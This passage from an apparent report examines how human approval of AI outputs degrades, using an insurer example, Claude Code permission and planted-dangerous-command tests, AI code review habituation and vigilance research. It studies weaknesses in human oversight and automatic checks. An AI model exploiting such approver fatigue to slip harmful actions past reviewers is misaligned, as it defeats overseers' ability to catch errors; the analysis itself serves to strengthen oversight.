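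An approver also has less reason to check if checking takes longer than doing the work. Researchers at Dartmouth studied 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors and compared real replies with AI drafts. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), physicians may spend more time editing the drafts than writing the replies themselves. A busy physician could discard the drafts or send them without enough editing.

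All participants in these experiments could reject the AI's advice, yet many accepted wrong advice. Letting approvers refuse is therefore not enough to make human approval effective. The experiments do not test what happens when refusing creates extra work or other problems for the approver, as it often does at work. Suppose the insurer expects each approver to clear 15 answers an hour, and a rejection takes 20 minutes because it requires a written report. One rejection then takes as long as five reviews, and an approver who rejects several answers in a morning will miss the target. To prevent this, the insurer could count each rejection as five reviews or have someone else write the report.

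### How people approve what agents do

Coding agents provide the most data on approval in everyday use, because many of them ask permission before they act. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user to approve each action by default. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with about 5% for new users.

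Users may get tired of approving actions and stop checking them. Anthropic interprets the figures as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts Anthropic's text, also includes the possibility that some people were changing the settings to suit their preferences, since manual approval was the default. The more frequent interruptions suggest that experienced users keep watching. But the figures do not measure whether they interrupted the right steps, and an interruption may come after the damage.

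The same disagreement arises over people who review code written by AI agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 reviewers on public software projects through 11,429 reviews. From the first tenth of the reviewers' reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell over the period.

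Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had only become more trusting would have kept inspecting the code as closely. However, comments are a poor measure of inspection, since a reviewer who reads every line of faultless code has nothing to comment on. Better code would therefore also produce more approvals and fewer comments, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. The change in reviewers' behavior was also fairly modest, as the follow-up study *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) points out, and 28% of the reviewers became less approving.

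A high approval rate alone doesn't show that approvers are careless. If 2% of the insurer's answers are hallucinated, a perfect approver will accept the other 98%. To tell whether approvers are fatigued or have good reason to trust the answers, someone has to plant errors and check who catches them.

Anthropic tested how often human approvers catch dangerous commands before it made an automatic check the default in Claude Code in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for a coding task. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless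 of session length.

The decline over a session is the best evidence here for fatigue, although testers who saw more than 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because the automatic check is its product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake. The announcement gives no figure for how often the automatic check wrongly blocked safe commands.

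### Why rare errors are easy to miss

When an assistant makes fewer mistakes, each remaining one can be harder to catch. Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, and in 2013 they found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites both papers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern in people who label data. As targets became more common, the labellers missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

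Human approvers miss errors partly because their attention fades. In experiments from 1948 to 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for rare signals, and their detection got much worse within the first half hour, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026).

But a fully alert approver will also miss more errors when errors are rare, because most suspicions then turn out to be groundless. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong one takes effect, and *W* the cost of rejecting a sound one. An approver who notices something odd has to consider how much more often that oddity appears in wrong outputs than in sound ones. To keep total costs as low as possible, the approver should reject an output only if this ratio is greater than

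(1 − *p*) × *W* / (*p* × *L*).

Suppose a wrong answer costs the insurer ten times as much as a wrong rejection. Suppose also that the approver's suspicion follows a bell curve for sound answers and another for wrong ones, with the two averages two standard deviations apart. The same approver, with the same skill and the same motives, would get these results:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Ratio needed to reject | Wrong answers caught | Sound answers rejected |
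|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9 | 58% | 4% |
| 25% | 0.3 | 95% | 35% |

Checking less closely can also be reasonable when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) considers a financial brief with nine figures, where checking each figure takes three minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking all nine takes 27 minutes, which saves time overall only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. The researchers tested an AI reviewer on this task, but no people. The AI checked more as the stated error rate rose, though not in the way their theory predicted.

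A better assistant may therefore help the insurer less than it expects. Suppose the assistant hallucinates in 4% of answers and approvers catch 60% of those, so 1.6% of answers are approved with a hallucination. The insurer then buys a model that hallucinates in only 2% of answers. If approvers check less carefully and catch only 20% of those, 1.6% of answers are still approved with a hallucination.

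Errors were far more common in most of these experiments than at the insurer. Four of Biro's 18 drafts were wrong (22%), as were 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and about half of the AI's puzzle answers. Approvers who see one error in 50 may do worse. But they would be dealing with real customers, which might make them more careful.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The insurer can run such a test on its own approvers by putting hallucinated answers found in past audits into the approval queue under invented customers' names. The software records whether the approver stops or corrects each answer, and does not send any of them, even if the approver accepts them. The insurer should tell approvers that it runs these tests, but not when.

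If approvers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 46% to 72%. If each review costs $4 and the error rate is 2%, the average loss per error at which review pays for itself could be from about $278 to $435.

Fifty planted errors are too few to compare individual approvers. If five approvers get ten each, one who catches six has a catch rate with a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 83%. The insurer would need nearly 100 planted errors in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%.

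The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. A wrong deadline of 300 days is easier to catch than a wrong deadline of 60 days, so the planted errors should include outdated rules and omissions in roughly the proportions that audits find.

Planting too many hallucinations would also distort the result. If an approver normally sees 20 hallucinations in 1,000 answers, adding 50 more raises the error rate from 2% to almost 7%, and the approver may start to look harder. The insurer's automatic check flags 13,000 answers each month, of which about 3,200 are already hallucinated, so 50 more would make hardly any difference.

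The labelling study suggests that people are less likely to miss errors when errors are more common, so planting errors regularly might improve the catch rate as well as measure it. None of the experiments with AI drafts tested whether it does.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The insurer could ask for approval less often and choose the cases better. Claude Code's users rejected 3% of its requests to run a command or take a similar step, but 39% of its plans. They may have rejected many plans because they wanted something different rather than because they had found an error, but they were evidently reading the plans. The fall in the testers' catch rate after 50 requests also suggests that fewer requests would help. This evidence is indirect because Anthropic did not give similar people different numbers of requests.

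Sending approvers fewer answers means that some errors never reach them. At the middle threshold described earlier, approvers who catch 60% of the 3,200 hallucinated answers in their queue stop 1,920. At the strict threshold, they would see 4,360 answers, of which about 2,400 are hallucinated. They would have to catch more than 80% of those to stop more errors than at the middle threshold, but they would have three times as long for each answer.

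Better evidence supports warnings about particular answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to work through six cases with or without such warnings. ChatGPT's recommendations contained serious errors in three of the cases. The warning group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on the average rating from three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

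The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Models often make the same mistakes, and a green light could also make things worse when all three models share ChatGPT's mistake. Chanda and colleagues suggest a related design that shows whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject, but they have not tested it.

Approvers could also make their own judgement before they see the draft, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Chanda's physicians answered first and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. The pathology experts also estimated first, and they dropped a correct judgement in 7% of assessments. That percentage is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional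 resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, so the order may not matter much for overall accuracy.

An independent judgement is most practical when the answer is a date or an amount. For example, the approver could look up the reporting deadline and type "30 days" before seeing the draft. The software would hold the draft if it gave a different number, so the approver wouldn't have to notice the discrepancy. This is less practical for a whole letter, because the assistant would save little work if the approver had to write the letter first.

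A second reviewer also helps, but less so the more often both miss the same errors. If two approvers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, they catch about 74%, by the formula given earlier for pairs of checkers. In an extreme case from Anthropic's test, the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check had allowed, so requiring both the check and the testers to approve each command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

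The insurer should let any one approver stop an answer instead of taking a majority vote. In the labelling study, adding more people's judgements generally reduced misses, but not where individuals already missed more than half of the targets. For example, if three independent approvers each miss 60% of errors, a majority vote misses 65%, but they miss only 22% if one objection is enough to stop an answer. This rule also rejects more sound answers. If each approver wrongly rejects 3% of them, the three together reject almost 9%.

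### Whether weak approval is better than none

Supporters of approval gates can reply that imperfect review is better than none. The physicians who missed two thirds of the flawed drafts still kept the other third from reaching patients. When the insurer cannot recover a payment, stopping one error in three may be well worth $4 a review.

This reply assumes that nothing else changes when the insurer adds the gate, but people may adjust to it. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, Skitka and colleagues tested this in a 1999 flight simulation. People with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to warn them about, while people without the aid missed 3%. An approver who believes the automatic check has already found the errors may relax in the same way. The staff who maintain the policy documents may also relax if they believe an approver will catch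 their mistakes.

Customers may also become less careful if they know that staff check the answers. Suppose that without human approval, customers notice 10% of hallucinated answers in time, so 90 in every 100 cause harm. The insurer then adds approvers who catch 5%, the rate among Anthropic's testers after many requests, and labels each answer "checked by our staff". If customers now notice only 5% of the remaining errors, about 90 in every 100 still cause harm, and the insurer is also paying for the reviews. If approvers caught 60%, only 38 would cause harm, so this objection applies mainly when approvers catch very few errors.

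Requiring human approval can also misplace blame. In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. According to the same article, he concluded that such oversight often shifts responsibility onto the person who clicked "approve". The insurer, for example, could discipline a claims handler for accepting a 60-day deadline but leave last year's policy in the document store, where it would keep causing the same error for every other handler.

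The insurer can watch for these effects by auditing random drafts before and after approval. If the share of drafts containing hallucinations rises after the approval step is introduced, people earlier in the process have probably started to rely on it.
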